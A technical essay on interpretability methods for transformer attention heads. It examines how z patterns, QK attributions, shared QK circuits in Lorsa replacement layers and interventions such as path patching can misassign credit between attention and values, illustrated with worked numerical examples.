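To find out what a Lorsa head does, He and colleagues look at the tokens on which it is most active and at its z patterns there. They found the results encouraging, but in their 2025 discussion of shared QK circuits they cautioned that a z pattern is "an artifact of Q, K and V". Each entry in the pattern gives only the product $A_{ij} v_j$, which is one term of the sum $z_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij} v_j$ that gives the head's activation at position $i$. The attention weight $A_{ij}$ depends on the query at position $i$ and the keys at all positions up to $i$, while the value $v_j = w_v \cdot x_j$ depends on the vector $x_j$ at position $j$.

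### Attribution by source position

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, used an earlier trace of the same kind, direct feature attribution (DFA). They trained SAEs on the outputs of whole attention layers, which they took before the output matrix by placing the heads' averaged value vectors end to end. If $v_j^h$ is the value vector of head $h$ at position $j$ and $w_h$ is the part of a feature's encoder direction that reads from head $h$, the contribution of position $j$ to the feature's pre-activation is

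$$\text{DFA}_j = \sum_h A_{ij}^h \left( w_h \cdot v_j^h \right).$$

On the prompt "So Dave is a really good friend isn't", Kissane and colleagues traced a feature in layer 10 of GPT2-small from the last token. The word "is" contributed 0.52, "friend" 0.31 and "Dave" only 0.11. They then traced back from "is", found features about Dave, and concluded that the model carries information about him through that word.

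The 0.52 is a sum over 12 heads. One head could supply all of it, or one could supply 0.9 while another subtracts 0.38. A z pattern avoids this problem because each entry comes from one attention weight and one value. He et al. see this as an advantage over DFA, since it makes QK attribution possible for behaviours that the original model spreads over several heads.

Like attribution graphs, DFA treats attention patterns as fixed and leaves them unexplained. A z pattern includes the attention weights but doesn't explain them either.

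He and colleagues also used z patterns in automated interpretability tests of their heads. In 24 comparisons across the layers of Pythia-160M, Lorsa heads scored higher than SAE features in 6 cases and lower in 3, with no significant difference in the other 15. A head can score well on these tests even if nobody knows whether its attention or its values account for the pattern.

### Equal contributions with different causes

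If a head gives a position an attention weight of 0.8 and reads a value of 0.5 there, the position contributes 0.4. An attention weight of 0.1 and a value of 4 also give 0.4, so the entry in the z pattern is the same in both cases. But adding 0.1 to the value raises the contribution by 0.08 in the first case and by only 0.01 in the second.

A position can also receive a lot of attention and contribute almost nothing to the output. Language models often direct spare attention to the token that marks the start of the text. Chen, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Every Component is a Lookup*, examined this token in three GPT2-small heads that copy the correct name in sentences like the earlier one about Mary and John. They multiplied each position's value vector by the output matrix and measured the result's cosine similarity to the attention output. Over ten prompts, the similarity averaged 0.93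 for the correct name and 0.08 for the start token. Attention weights would overstate the start token's influence on the output. A trace that includes the values corrects this, but it cannot show why the heads attended to the name.

### Dividing a change between attention and value

Suppose a researcher wants to know why a head is more active on one prompt than on another. At one position the attention weight rises from 0.2 to 0.8 and the value from 1 to 3, and all other positions have a value of zero. The activation rises from 0.2 to 2.4, an increase of 2.2.

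The amount of this increase due to attention depends on whether attention or the value changes first. The 0.6 rise in attention adds 0.6 if it happens while the value is still 1, but 1.8 if it happens after the value has risen to 3.

| Order of the changes | Credit to attention | Credit to value |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, then value | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| Value, then attention | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| Average of both orders | 1.2 | 1.0 |

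The disagreement comes from an interaction term. With $\Delta A$ and $\Delta v$ for the two changes, the increase is

$$\Delta A \cdot v + A \cdot \Delta v + \Delta A \cdot \Delta v = 0.6 + 0.4 + 1.2.$$

The last term, more than half of the total, exists only because both factors changed. Whichever factor changes last receives all of it.

The average in the bottom row is the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory that averages each participant's credit over all possible orders. For two factors, it gives each half of the interaction. The rule is symmetric and the credits add up to the total, but nothing in the head's computation makes an equal split more correct than any other split.

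The result also depends on the baseline. If attention and value are both zero in the baseline, the whole contribution is interaction, and the Shapley value splits it in half. The position with weight 0.8 and value 0.5 and the position with weight 0.1 and value 4 then get the same split, 0.2 for attention and 0.2 for value, even though the difference between these two cases was the reason to account for attention and value separately.

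### How one attention score affects the activation

A change in attention never affects only one position, because the weights must add up to one. If the score $s_{ij}$ rises slightly, the softmax raises $A_{ij}$ at a rate of $A_{ij}(1 - A_{ij})$ and lowers every other weight $A_{ik}$ at a rate of $A_{ij}A_{ik}$. Multiplying these rates by the values and adding them up gives

$$\frac{\partial z_i}{\partial s_{ij}} = A_{ij}(1 - A_{ij})\,v_j - \sum_{k \ne j} A_{ij} A_{ik} v_k = A_{ij}\,(v_j - z_i).$$

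The activation $z_i$ is the weighted average of all the values, so a higher score at position $j$ raises the activation only if the value there is above the current average. In the following example, which reuses the scores 2, 1 and 0 with invented values, the activation is 1.40.

| Position | Attention weight | Value | Contribution to $z$ | Effect of its score on $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 | −0.27 |
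| Second | 0.24 | 3 | 0.73 | 0.39 |
| Third | 0.09 | 0 | 0 | −0.13 |

The first position supplies almost half of the activation, but attending to it more would make the head less active. If its score rises from 2 to 3, the activation falls to 1.19, because the first position takes weight away from the second, where the value is higher. If the head could not attend to the first position, the activation would rise to 2.19. A researcher who saw only the z pattern would probably expect the opposite. Heads that share a QK circuit have the same attention weights but different values, so the same increase in a score can raise one head's activation and lower another's.

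The two contributions of 0.4 also have different derivatives. If all other positions have a value of zero, the derivative with respect to the score is 0.8 × (0.5 − 0.4) = 0.08 in the high-attention case and 0.1 × (4 − 0.4) = 0.36 in the low-attention case, so the low-attention contribution is more sensitive to the score. The high-attention contribution is more sensitive to the value, because its value is multiplied by 0.8 rather than 0.1.

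But a small derivative doesn't mean that attention was unimportant. Suppose a head gives one position a weight of 0.99 and reads a value of 2 there and zeros everywhere else. The derivative is only about 0.02, because the weight has almost no room to grow. But if the head couldn't attend to that position, the activation would fall from 1.98 to zero.

A feature at an earlier position can affect the activation through both the key and the value, since the head computes both from the same vector. For a small change $\delta$ in $x_j$, the effect at a later position $i$ is

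$$\delta z_i \approx A_{ij}\,(w_v \cdot \delta) + A_{ij}\,(v_j - z_i)\left( x_i^\top W_{QK}\, \delta \right).$$

The first term is the effect through the value and the second is the effect through the key. Suppose a small increase in a feature at the second position in the table raises the value there at a rate of 0.4 and the score at a rate of 1. The activation then rises at a rate of 0.10 through the value and 0.39 through the key. If a researcher keeps the attention weights fixed and divides the z pattern among the features at each position, the result includes only the smaller effect, through the value.

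For very small changes, the two effects add up almost exactly, because their interaction is a product of two small numbers. The ambiguity returns when a researcher removes a whole feature, because this usually changes both the attention weight and the value substantially. A z pattern has no separate entry for the query, although a change at position $i$ can alter every score in the sum at once.

### Score terms that cancel

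Adding the same amount to every score leaves the attention pattern unchanged, so the effects in the last column of the table must add up to zero, apart from rounding. QK attributions explain one score at a time, so sorting their terms by size can put a term with no effect on the head at the top. Suppose the attribution for the second position lists a term of 5 that has the same size at all three positions, and a term of 0.5 that occurs only at the second. The larger term has no effect on the head, but removing the smaller one lowers the activation from 1.40 to 1.23.

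In plain attention, terms with the key-side bias cancel, as noted earlier, but terms that pair the query-side bias with a key-side feature do not, because the feature is active at some positions and not others. The general tendency to attend to names that Kamath and colleagues found comes from this kind of pairing. With rotary position encoding, even the key-side bias contributes different amounts at different distances, so its terms no longer cancel exactly.

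Most terms are neither constant nor confined to one position. If a term adds $t_{ij}$ to the score at each position $j$, and these amounts are small, its effect on the activation is approximately

$$\sum_j A_{ij}\,(v_j - z_i)\,t_{ij}.$$

This is the covariance between the term and the values, weighted by attention. A term raises the activation if it tends to be larger where the values are higher. If two positions have the same value, a term can move attention between them without affecting the activation. To judge whether a term matters, a researcher therefore needs its size at every position and the head's values, but a QK attribution for a single score provides neither.

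### Credit for a match between query and key

Even within a single score, credit can't be divided cleanly between the query and the key, because each term in a QK attribution is a product of factors from both sides. In the earlier "Aunt Sally" example, the "Aunt" feature on the query side and the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature on the key side together contributed 3 to the score. Removing either feature removes all 3, so if each were credited with the drop its removal causes, the credits would add up to 6.

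A key-side feature often has no fixed effect on an attention score, because its effect depends on the query. Kissane and colleagues found an example in GPT2-small. They split the attention score from the last word of a sentence to the second name into contributions from pairs of query-side and key-side features. The second name is the correct next word in "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", but not in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The same two key-side features, both active on names that follow "and", accounted for most of the key's contribution in both kinds of sentence, but they raised the score in the first and lowered it in the second. The direction depended on query-side features that indicated whether the repeated name had come before or after "and". Eight pairs of features explained 62 percent of the variance in the scores over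 100 prompts, while terms involving SAE errors explained about 15 percent.

Earlier work, such as *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024), had already split scores into pairs of features. Because a score can have thousands of pairs, current tools also show marginal totals. The marginal total of a query-side feature is the sum of its terms with everything on the key side, and vice versa. The lists of contributors in Neuronpedia's circuit tracer, which Lin, Chanin and Hanna announced in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (2026), include both marginal totals and single pairs.

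The "Aunt Sally" score looks like this without its error terms:

| | Key: "name of an aunt or uncle" | Key: "first name" | Query-side total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query: "Aunt" | 3 | 0.4 | 3.4 |
| Query: bias | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Key-side total | 3 | 1 | 4 |

The query-side totals add up to 4, and so do the key-side totals. All four contributors together add up to 8, because every pair is counted once on each side. The "Aunt" feature's 3.4 and the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature's 3 come mostly from the same match. The totals can be used to rank features within one side, but a query-side total and a key-side total are not separate shares of the score.

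Marginal totals also don't show which features match. Kamath and colleagues describe a prompt in which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a second mention of "Aunt Mary" with "Sue". A query-side "Mary" feature interacts with a key-side feature for the token after "Mary", and a query-side aunt-or-uncle feature interacts with a key-side feature of the same kind. The crossed pairs contribute little. If each matching pair contributed 2 and each crossed pair nothing, all four marginal totals would be 2. The totals would be the same if all four pairs contributed 1, although the head would no longer match particular features. Terms with opposite signs can also cancel in a total, so a feature with large effects in two pairs may disappear from the list.

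### Separate branches in UNPACK

UNPACK (Chen et al., May 2026) credits the QK path separately from the value path. It uses a single run of the original model and requires no interventions, gradients or trained replacement. It starts with each component's direct contribution to the output and passes this credit back to the input tokens.

At an attention head, UNPACK first divides the credit among source positions. In the main version it does this at the first step in proportion to the attention weight times how far the value pushes the output towards the predicted word, and at later steps by the attention weight alone. It then passes the credit for each position to earlier components along three branches:

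- The key branch divides credit according to what each component at the source position adds to the attention score through the key.
- The query branch does the same for components at the query position.
- The value branch divides credit according to what each component contributes through the value and output matrices.

The output is a list of paths in which every step through a head is labeled with its branch. However, Chen and colleagues did not measure how much credit each branch deserves. They gave each branch a fixed weight of one third, so the query and key branches together always receive two thirds of the credit and the value branch one third. UNPACK would use this split whether a contribution depends on high attention or on a large value. Even a head that always attends to the previous token, whatever the text, would pass two thirds of its credit to the query and key branches.

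Including all three branches still improved the results. Chen and colleagues tested UNPACK on 100 prompts with two names, like the ones above. The best version with only the key branch gave the correct name the most credit on 21 percent of prompts, while the best version with all three branches did so on 97 percent. Within each branch, the method also recovered connections that earlier research had found in GPT2-small. In the key branch of the induction heads, for example, heads that attend to the previous token had a median rank of 3 among earlier heads. But a researcher must know which branch to look in. When Chen and colleagues ranked components by their total credit over all paths, MLPs and early heads ranked higher simply because many paths led through them.

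UNPACK only partly accounts for terms that cancel. Chen and colleagues measure how strongly an earlier component influences attention by the standard deviation of its contributions to the attention scores, which is zero if the component adds the same amount at every key. But their formula for dividing credit within the key branch uses the component's contribution to a single score, without this correction, so a component that adds the same amount at every key can still receive credit for attention it didn't affect.

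They also compared the influence scores with the damage caused by removing each component from the input of later attention layers. Across five Pythia models, the average rank correlation between score and damage, among components of the same layer, was between 0.72 and 0.86. The scores are therefore useful for finding components that matter to attention layers. But these layers compute queries, keys and values from the same input, so removing a component disrupts all three. The experiment cannot show whether the damage came from changed attention patterns or changed values.

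## How a shared circuit leads to credit for the wrong component

To explain an edge in an attribution graph, Kamath and colleagues use the edge's head loadings to find the heads that carried it, then read those heads' QK attributions for the two positions it connects. Neuronpedia's Lorsa graphs shorten this procedure because each Lorsa head is a node with its own list of contributing features. Lin and colleagues write that researchers can learn from these lists why a Lorsa feature attends from one position to another.

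That is accurate about attention, but the node stands for the head's activation, and heads with the same attention pattern can have very different activations.

Heads in a QK-sharing group have the same attention scores. A QK attribution decomposes only these scores, so for a given prompt and pair of positions it produces the same list of terms for every head in the group. But the heads read different values and write in different directions, so the same change in attention affects their outputs differently. The list alone therefore cannot show which terms matter to a particular head.

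OpenMOSS's documentation counts the two kinds of circuit separately, as "QK heads" and one-dimensional "OV heads". In these terms, a QK attribution describes a QK head, and each Lorsa node in a graph is an OV head.

Two heads in a group can have different feature lists when the lists are compiled over a whole dataset, because the heads are active at different positions. For the summary page of each Lorsa head, He and colleagues removed one feature at a time from the query side or the key side, recomputed the attention pattern, and measured the change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. They did this only at positions where the head was active, and kept the largest value in a million tokens. But at any position where both heads are active, removing a feature gives the same divergence for both.

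### Opposite effects within one group

In this example with invented numbers, three Lorsa heads share the attention pattern (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) over three positions and differ only in the values they read there. The table gives the rate at which each head's activation changes as the score at the first position rises, using the derivative from the discussion of z patterns. The last column gives each activation if the researcher removes a feature pair that contributes 1 to that score.

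| Head | Values | Activation | Effect of the first score | Activation after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 0, 0 | 1.0 | +0.5 | 0.54 |
| B | 0, 2, 0 | 0.6 | −0.3 | 0.88 |
| C | 1, 1, 1 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |

The feature pair makes head A more active and head B less active. It has no effect on head C, which reads the same value everywhere and so has an activation of 1 whatever the attention pattern. Yet all three heads have the same QK attribution, and removing the pair changes their shared pattern by a divergence of 0.12. If a researcher used the pair to explain why each head is active, the explanation would be right for A, have the wrong sign for B and be irrelevant to C. In a Lorsa layer, removing the pair could also change which heads the top-K rule keeps, because it lowers A's activation and raises B's.

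Two arithmetic heads in layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B are a possible example of this. Head 3646 responds to additions whose second number ends in 2, and head 3648 responds to additions whose second number ends in 4. They differ in the same way on subtractions, depending on the last digit of the smaller number. If consecutive heads shared a QK circuit in the original experiments, as they do in OpenMOSS's current code, both belong to the same group of 128 heads.

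On the prompt "36+62=", the two heads would then attend to "62" with the same weight. Suppose the QK attribution for that position contained a key-side feature for numbers ending in 2. This feature would appear with the same size in the lists for head 3646, which is selective for the digit 2, and head 3648, which prefers the digit 4. The heads' different preferences would therefore have to come from their values. A reader who saw only the list for head 3646 could easily, but wrongly, conclude that the feature makes the head selective for 2.

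Feature pairs can also have opposite effects on heads with separate QK circuits, but the QK attributions then reveal the difference. Kamath and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku in one prompt whether a banana is yellow and in another whether it is red. They found "concordance heads", which carried the important edges in the yellow case, and "discordance heads", which carried them in the red case. The pair of "yellow" on the query side and "banana" on the key side raised the scores of the concordance heads and lowered those of the discordance heads. The pair of "red" and "banana" did the reverse.

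If a concordance head and a discordance head shared a QK circuit, they would attend to "banana" equally whether the statement was true or false. A replacement layer that grouped them together would reproduce the original output poorly on such prompts, so training should keep them apart. Misattribution is mainly a problem for behaviours whose attention patterns usually agree.

Such behaviours seem to be common. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained multi-token transcoders with 100,000 features on an 18-layer transformer. There were often several features that combined the original heads with nearly identical weights, so they had nearly the same attention pattern and could differ only in the information they moved. Many of these clusters of features made sense as a group. One contained features that identify the current token's place in a sentence or clause, and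 another contained features for induction in code.

In these preliminary results, the cluster sizes followed a smooth power law with no preferred size, so nothing corresponds to Lorsa's fixed groups of 64 or 128 heads. A Lorsa layer may have to split a large family of behaviours across several groups, or fill a group with largely unrelated heads. The second possibility would explain why He and colleagues found no clear connection in meaning between the members of some groups.

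### Does every term really affect every head?

One could object that heads sharing a QK circuit should also share a list, because every feature pair that raises a score for one head raises it for all of them. On this view, the heads may respond differently, but their attention has the same cause.

This is true inside the replacement layer, but researchers build the replacement to learn about the original model, where the same behaviours may have separate causes. The following example, again with invented numbers, shows how the replacement and the original can differ in this way.

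Suppose two original heads attend to three keys. The M head gives the first key a score of 4 if feature M is present there, and the T head gives it a score of 4 if feature T is present. All other scores are zero. In the replacement, two Lorsa heads copy the same information as the original heads, but they share a QK circuit that adds 2 to the first key's score if M is present and 2 if T is present. The table shows the attention each head pays to the first key.

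| Features at the first key | Original M head | Original T head | Each Lorsa head |
|---|---|---|---|
| M and T | 0.965 | 0.965 | 0.965 |
| M alone | 0.965 | 0.333 | 0.787 |
| T alone | 0.333 | 0.965 | 0.787 |
| Neither | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |

On a prompt with both features, the replacement's output is exactly right. The QK attribution assigns 2 each to M and T for both Lorsa heads. In the original model, M contributes the whole score of one head and nothing to the other, so half of the credit for each Lorsa head goes to a feature that contributes nothing to the corresponding original head's score.

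This can happen even when the replacement exactly matches the original model on the prompt under study. Hanna and Ameisen note that a replacement with error terms behaves identically to the original model only on the given input, because the error terms are specific to that input. A researcher who saw large error nodes would at least know that something was missing. In the example with M and T, the replacement matches without any error terms, so the researcher would not have that clue.

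*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) holds MLP replacements to a higher standard, that perturbing the replacement should have the same effect as perturbing the original. The shared circuit fails this test, because removing T leaves the original M head's attention at 0.965 but lowers its Lorsa counterpart's attention to 0.787. Detecting the mistake therefore requires intervening on the original model or using a prompt where the two features occur separately.

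A trained Lorsa layer is less likely to contain such a circuit if M and T often occur separately, because the shared circuit then produces wrong outputs, and these errors push training towards two separate circuits. The Pythia-160M replacement has 96 QK circuits for 12 original heads, so there is room for both. But this pressure is weak if the features nearly always occur together. Suppose the two heads write in perpendicular directions, and M occurs alone in one case out of a hundred and together with T in all the others. The squared error is then about 0.13 percent of the squared output. The layers in He and colleagues' comparison of starting weights left about 11 percent of the variance unexplained, so an average error figure would not reveal a mismatch of this size.

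The example shows only that the mistake is possible. To find out how often it happens, researchers would have to compare what causes attention in Lorsa heads with what causes it in the original heads. Measuring output error cannot replace that comparison.

### Weighting the list by each head's values

One possible fix is to replace each term in the list with its effect on the individual head's activation, using the earlier formula for terms that vary across positions. Heads in the same group then have different lists.

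In the example with heads A and B, suppose pair P adds 0.4 to the scores at the first two positions, and pair R adds 0.1 to the score at the second position only. The approximate weighted effects are as follows.

| Feature pair | First score | Second score | Effect on A | Effect on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.4 | 0.4 | +0.08 | +0.05 |
| R | 0 | 0.1 | −0.03 | +0.04 |

In the QK attribution for the second position, pair P is four times as large as pair R. But for head B, the two pairs have almost the same effect, because P also draws attention to the first position, where B reads nothing. For head A, the pairs have opposite effects.

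Some evidence also supports taking the values into account. Jermyn and colleagues compared features learned jointly with how attention moves them against SAE features passed through the single head that moved them most. The jointly learned features were somewhat cleaner and more interpretable. In another comparison, SAE features learned without regard to attention were substantially harder to interpret once the researchers attached an attention step to them. They concluded that where a model attends and what it copies are probably coupled. If so, an account of attention that leaves out the copied information would miss part of the behaviour even if it were correct about every attention score.

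Weighting corrects the ranking for small changes within the replacement, but it does not help with the original model because the calculation uses no information about the original heads. In the example with M and T, both features add 2 to the same score, so they receive equal weighted credit for each Lorsa head, whatever the values are.

### What Lorsa's interpretability tests measured

He and colleagues found that individual Lorsa heads were about as easy to interpret as SAE features, which might also seem to answer the concern. Their automated test used 100 heads or features on each side of a comparison.

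OpenAI's GPT-4o received texts on which a head was highly active, along with either the head's activation at each token or the z patterns for the most active tokens. It wrote a one-sentence explanation of what the head responded to or where it attended, then used that explanation to predict these values for four highly activating texts and four random ones. The scores estimate how well a short explanation captures what a head does.

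GPT-4o did not receive attention scores, QK attributions, or attention weights separate from the values. The instructions for z patterns called the numbers an attention map, although each was the product of an attention weight and a value. For head B in the earlier example, this "map" would be (0, 0.6, 0). GPT-4o would presumably have explained that the head attends to the second position, even though it attends most to the first. Such an explanation could earn a perfect score, because the numbers it has to predict are also products of weights and values.

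The test also scored each head separately. If the 100 heads from a layer were a random sample, they would include about one head from each of the 96 groups. Good scores therefore don't rule out any degree of confusion between heads in the same group. Scores were lower in deeper layers for both Lorsa heads and SAE features. He and colleagues attribute this either to less specialised heads or to the test's difficulty with long-range dependencies.

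Their arithmetic example is more impressive as a description of behaviour. Besides the three heads that move 36 on the prompt "36+62=", they found three heads in layer 15 that move 62. One responds when the second number ends in 2, another when it is from 55 to 99, and the third when it is from 38 to 63. Only 62 meets all three conditions. The three heads for 36 single out that number in the same way. He et al. identified these conditions by recording each head's activation on a 100 × 100 grid of sums, and checked them against the z patterns.

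A grid of this kind shows how a head's activation depends on the numbers, but not whether the head responds more strongly to numbers near 30 because it attends to them more or because it reads higher values from them. The z patterns agree with the grids, but they also combine attention and value, so they can't distinguish between these explanations either.

The case study that comes closest to examining the QK circuit is of an induction head in layer 5 of Pythia-160M that predicts "you". He and colleagues list the features that affect its attention most. The query-side features are for the current token, such as "thank" or "with", and the key-side features are for a preceding token of the same kind and for "you" itself. These features fit an induction head for "you" well. But the other 63 heads in its group have the same QK circuit, so they must attend to "you" just as strongly in this context,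 whatever they copy from it. The list supports the description of this head only when combined with the head's values and output, which also relate to "you".

In the abstract of the 2026 version, He and colleagues claim that Lorsa is also better than SAEs at discovering circuits. Their example of a fully traced circuit, including the interactions between queries and keys, is an induction circuit in a two-layer transformer, which was too limited to show more interesting behaviour. They also report failing in their early attempts to find Lorsa heads that work together through queries and keys, although this is what makes induction possible in ordinary models.

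### Distinct errors in assigning credit

A researcher can choose the wrong head in a group. Suppose someone searches a Lorsa layer for the head that uses a certain feature to attend to a number. The feature appears in the lists of all 128 heads in the group, so the lists don't show which one to choose. The heads' activations narrow the choice, but several heads with related functions can be active at once. Original heads with nearly identical patterns are a harder problem, because the way the output is divided among them is close to arbitrary.

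A researcher who has identified the right head can still choose the wrong feature pair. The largest term in the score may leave the head's activation unchanged or reduce it, as the pair at the first position did for heads C and B. Or the term may correctly explain the Lorsa head but not influence the original head behind it, as with M and T.

A separate error is to assign a Lorsa head to the wrong original head. The "you" head draws almost equally on heads 0 and 7 in layer 5 of Pythia-160M. Both are induction heads, but He and colleagues measured a contribution of 4.00 from head 0 to the model's overall induction behaviour and only 0.62 from head 7. Someone who traced the "you" head to the strongest induction head would therefore find head 0 and miss head 7.

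In the main text, He and colleagues report that about a quarter of Lorsa heads draw on several original heads, but in the appendix they put the share at about half. There, they count the fewest original heads that together account for more than 90 percent of a Lorsa head's output. About a quarter of the Lorsa heads need two, and another quarter need three or more. Because the method compares outputs, an original head can receive credit for a Lorsa head's output even if different features determine where the two attend.

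Credit also spreads widely under other methods. When Jermyn and colleagues restricted each feature of a multi-token transcoder to one original head, they usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error. In a case study in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025), the attribution ran through more than forty heads of an ordinary GPT-2 model. Naming only the head with the largest loading may therefore leave most of the credit unassigned.

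Finally, opposite head loadings can cancel, so that the researcher never examines the heads. This can happen in graphs of original heads, where an edge's weight is the sum of the loadings of all the heads in a layer. In the earlier "Aunt Sally" example, the source and target activations multiplied to 8 and the shared attention weight was 0.6. If two heads have OV factors of 0.5 and −0.48, their loadings are 2.4 and −2.3, and the edge has a weight of only 0.1. Hanna and Ameisen remove edges with little influence to make their graphs readable, and could easily remove this one.

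The cancellation persists when the heads share a QK circuit. Both loadings contain the same attention weight, so even if it rises to 0.9, the edge weight is still only 0.14. If the heads had separate circuits, another prompt could raise the first head's attention weight to 0.9 and lower the second's to 0.3. The edge weight would then be 2.4, and the researcher would notice both heads.

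## What interventions can and cannot separate

Head loadings and QK attributions are calculated from a single run of the model. An intervention changes one part of the computation, runs the rest again and measures the effect on the output, so it can show that a component influences the output. When heads share a QK circuit, a researcher can change one head's output without affecting the others, but any change to the shared queries or keys affects the whole group.

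### Five interventions on one group

The three Lorsa heads from the earlier example share the attention pattern (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). Head A reads the values (2, 0, 0), head B reads (0, 2, 0) and head C reads (1, 1, 1). Suppose the top-K rule keeps all three heads throughout, and they all add their activations to the same later feature. That feature then receives 1.0 + 0.6 + 1.0 = 2.6. Suppose also that a feature F is active at the first position, where it contributes 1 to the attention score, 1 to the value A reads and 0.4 to the value C reads.

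| Intervention | Change in A | Change in B | Change in C | Change in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove A's output | −1.0 | 0 | 0 | −1.0 |
| Remove F from A's value input | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Remove F from the group's key input | −0.46 | +0.28 | 0 | −0.18 |
| Remove F from the key input of an untied copy of A | −0.46 | 0 | 0 | −0.46 |
| Remove F from the residual stream, with the pattern frozen | −0.5 | 0 | −0.2 | −0.7 |

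Removing A's output works as well in a QK-sharing group as elsewhere, because each head has its own output. The result supports the claim that this output adds 1.0 to the later feature, but it would be the same if a feature other than F had drawn A's attention to the first position. For original heads with identical patterns, the result also depends on the arbitrary way the weights divide their joint output.

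The size of the effect depends on what replaces the head's output. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) replaces the outputs of a set of heads with zeros to measure how the model's benchmark performance changes without them. Replacing the output with its average over many prompts is a milder test. If a head always outputs some name, the average preserves the information that the output is a name and removes only the information about which name, so the experiment shows the importance of the part that varies.

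Removing F from A's value input shows whether A copies information that comes from F. The attention weights keep their normal values, so the experiment can't show whether F also influences where A attends.

Removing F from the group's key input tests this, but for all three heads at once. A loses almost half its activation and B gains, so the total falls by only 0.18. A researcher who measured only the total might conclude that F hardly matters for attention. The experiment supports a claim about the group's combined effect, which can be small even if the effects on individual heads are large.

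The researcher can isolate A by giving it a separate copy of the query and key weights and removing F only from that copy's input. In practice, this means computing the attention pattern without F and applying it to A alone. This lowers the total by 0.46. Doing the same for B raises the total by 0.28, and doing it for C leaves the total unchanged. The three effects add up to the group's −0.18, but they may not add up after later nonlinear layers.

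*How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) uses a similar method on a vision-language model with grouped-query attention, in which four heads share each set of keys. The researchers recompute one head's attention scores with keys from another input and leave the other three heads' keys unchanged. These heads don't share a full QK circuit, but the same procedure would work for a Lorsa head.

An untied copy puts the layer in a state no prompt could produce, because any real change to the keys would reach every member of the group. The result still validly measures how much of F's effect passes through A's attention. But it measures this in the replacement layer, so it would not expose the mistake in the earlier example with features M and T.

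Freezing the attention pattern while removing F from the residual stream measures F's effect through the values of all the heads together. Subtracting this from F's full effect does not isolate its effect through attention, because attention and values interact. Removing F lowers the total by 0.7 with the pattern frozen and by 0.56 when the group recomputes it, which suggests that the change in attention raised the total by 0.14. But removing F from the keys alone lowered the total by 0.18. The signs differ because the first position contributes less once F is also removed from the values, so attending elsewhere raises the total.

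### Path patching

Path patching measures how much one head affects a chosen later part of the model without going through other attention heads. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced it to study how GPT2-small completes the sentences about Mary and John. They worked as follows:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and on a version with three unrelated names, and record what each head outputs.
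2. Choose a head to test and a receiver, such as the model's final output or the queries of some later heads.
3. Run the original sentence again, but let the receiver see the tested head's output from the other sentence. The change can travel through the residual stream and the MLPs, while the other attention heads on the way keep their original outputs.
4. Recompute everything after the receiver and measure how far the model still prefers the correct name.

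The choice of receiver determines what the experiment shows. Wang and colleagues first used the final output as the receiver and found three "name mover" heads that raise the score of the correct name and two heads that lower it. They then used the name movers' queries as the receiver and found four earlier heads that steer the name movers away from the repeated name, which partly explains why the name movers attend where they do.

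*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) tests each input of an induction head separately. One hypothesis is that the keys depend only on a head that attends to the previous token. Another is that the queries depend only on the token at their own position, and a third is that the same holds for the values. To test a hypothesis, the researchers patch every path that should not matter if the hypothesis is true and check whether the model's predictions get worse.

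He et al. used path patching to find Lorsa heads that matter for particular tasks, including the arithmetic heads. They removed a head's output and let the effect reach the model's prediction only through the residual stream and MLPs. They also used a faster estimate, which multiplies a head's output by the gradient of the correct token's score.

Both methods start from a head's output, after the head has computed its attention. They therefore give the same result for two heads that attend to "62" because of different features but write the same vector. Path patching of this kind supports the claim that a Lorsa head helps produce the answer, but it doesn't explain why the head attends where it does. It can also miss heads that work mainly through other heads. For example, a previous-token head contributes to induction through the keys of later heads, and this version of path patching blocks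 that route.

Choosing a Lorsa head's query as the receiver instead, as Wang and colleagues did with the name movers, would change the attention of all 64 or 128 heads in its group, because they share that query. Separating them would again require an untied copy.

### Steering attention in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Kamath and colleagues tested their explanations of attention by changing features in the query and key inputs of original heads. In the "Aunt Sally" prompt, they first selected heads with high loadings on the edges from "Sally" to the second "Aunt", roughly 3 to 10 percent of the model's heads. They then scaled the "name of an aunt or uncle" features on the "Sally" token, but only where these features entered the selected heads' QK circuits, and left the values unchanged.

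Removing the features made the model predict generic aunt names instead of repeating "Sally". Since the edit didn't change what the heads could copy from "Sally", its effect must have started with a change in where they attended. The experiment shows that the selected heads need these features to produce the answer on this prompt, but not how much any one head contributed, because all of them changed together. The result could look the same whether or not some of the heads had nearly identical QK circuits.

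When Kamath and colleagues froze the attention patterns of all the heads they were not steering, they needed to steer fewer than half as many heads to get the same effect. They suspect that other heads normally compensate by attending to "Sally" when the steered heads stop, but they did not investigate this further.

The multiple-choice experiment tested a more specific prediction about how the model chooses option B in a question about the end of the Second World War. The QK attributions paired "correct answer" features on the key side with features for a multiple-choice context on the query side. The query-side bias also contributed, so the heads seem to favour correct answers in general. If this is how the model chooses B, moving the "correct answer" features to another option should change its choice.

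Kamath and colleagues reduced these features on the tokens of option B, first alone and then while adding them to option A or option C. They report that the experiments validated the mechanism. Moving a feature provides stronger evidence than removing it, because removal could change the answer just by disrupting the model, while moving it should make the model choose a particular wrong answer. The result supports the claim that these features guide the choice between options, but again only for the heads as a set. It doesn't explain how the model worked out that 1945 was correct, and error nodes hid most of the relevant inputs in the graph.

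In the banana prompts, the features at the start of the important edges were similar whether the statement said that bananas are yellow or red. They included generic features for nouns and some for bananas, and they did not explain why one statement led to "Yes" and the other to "No". The two cases differed in whether the concordance or discordance heads carried the edges.

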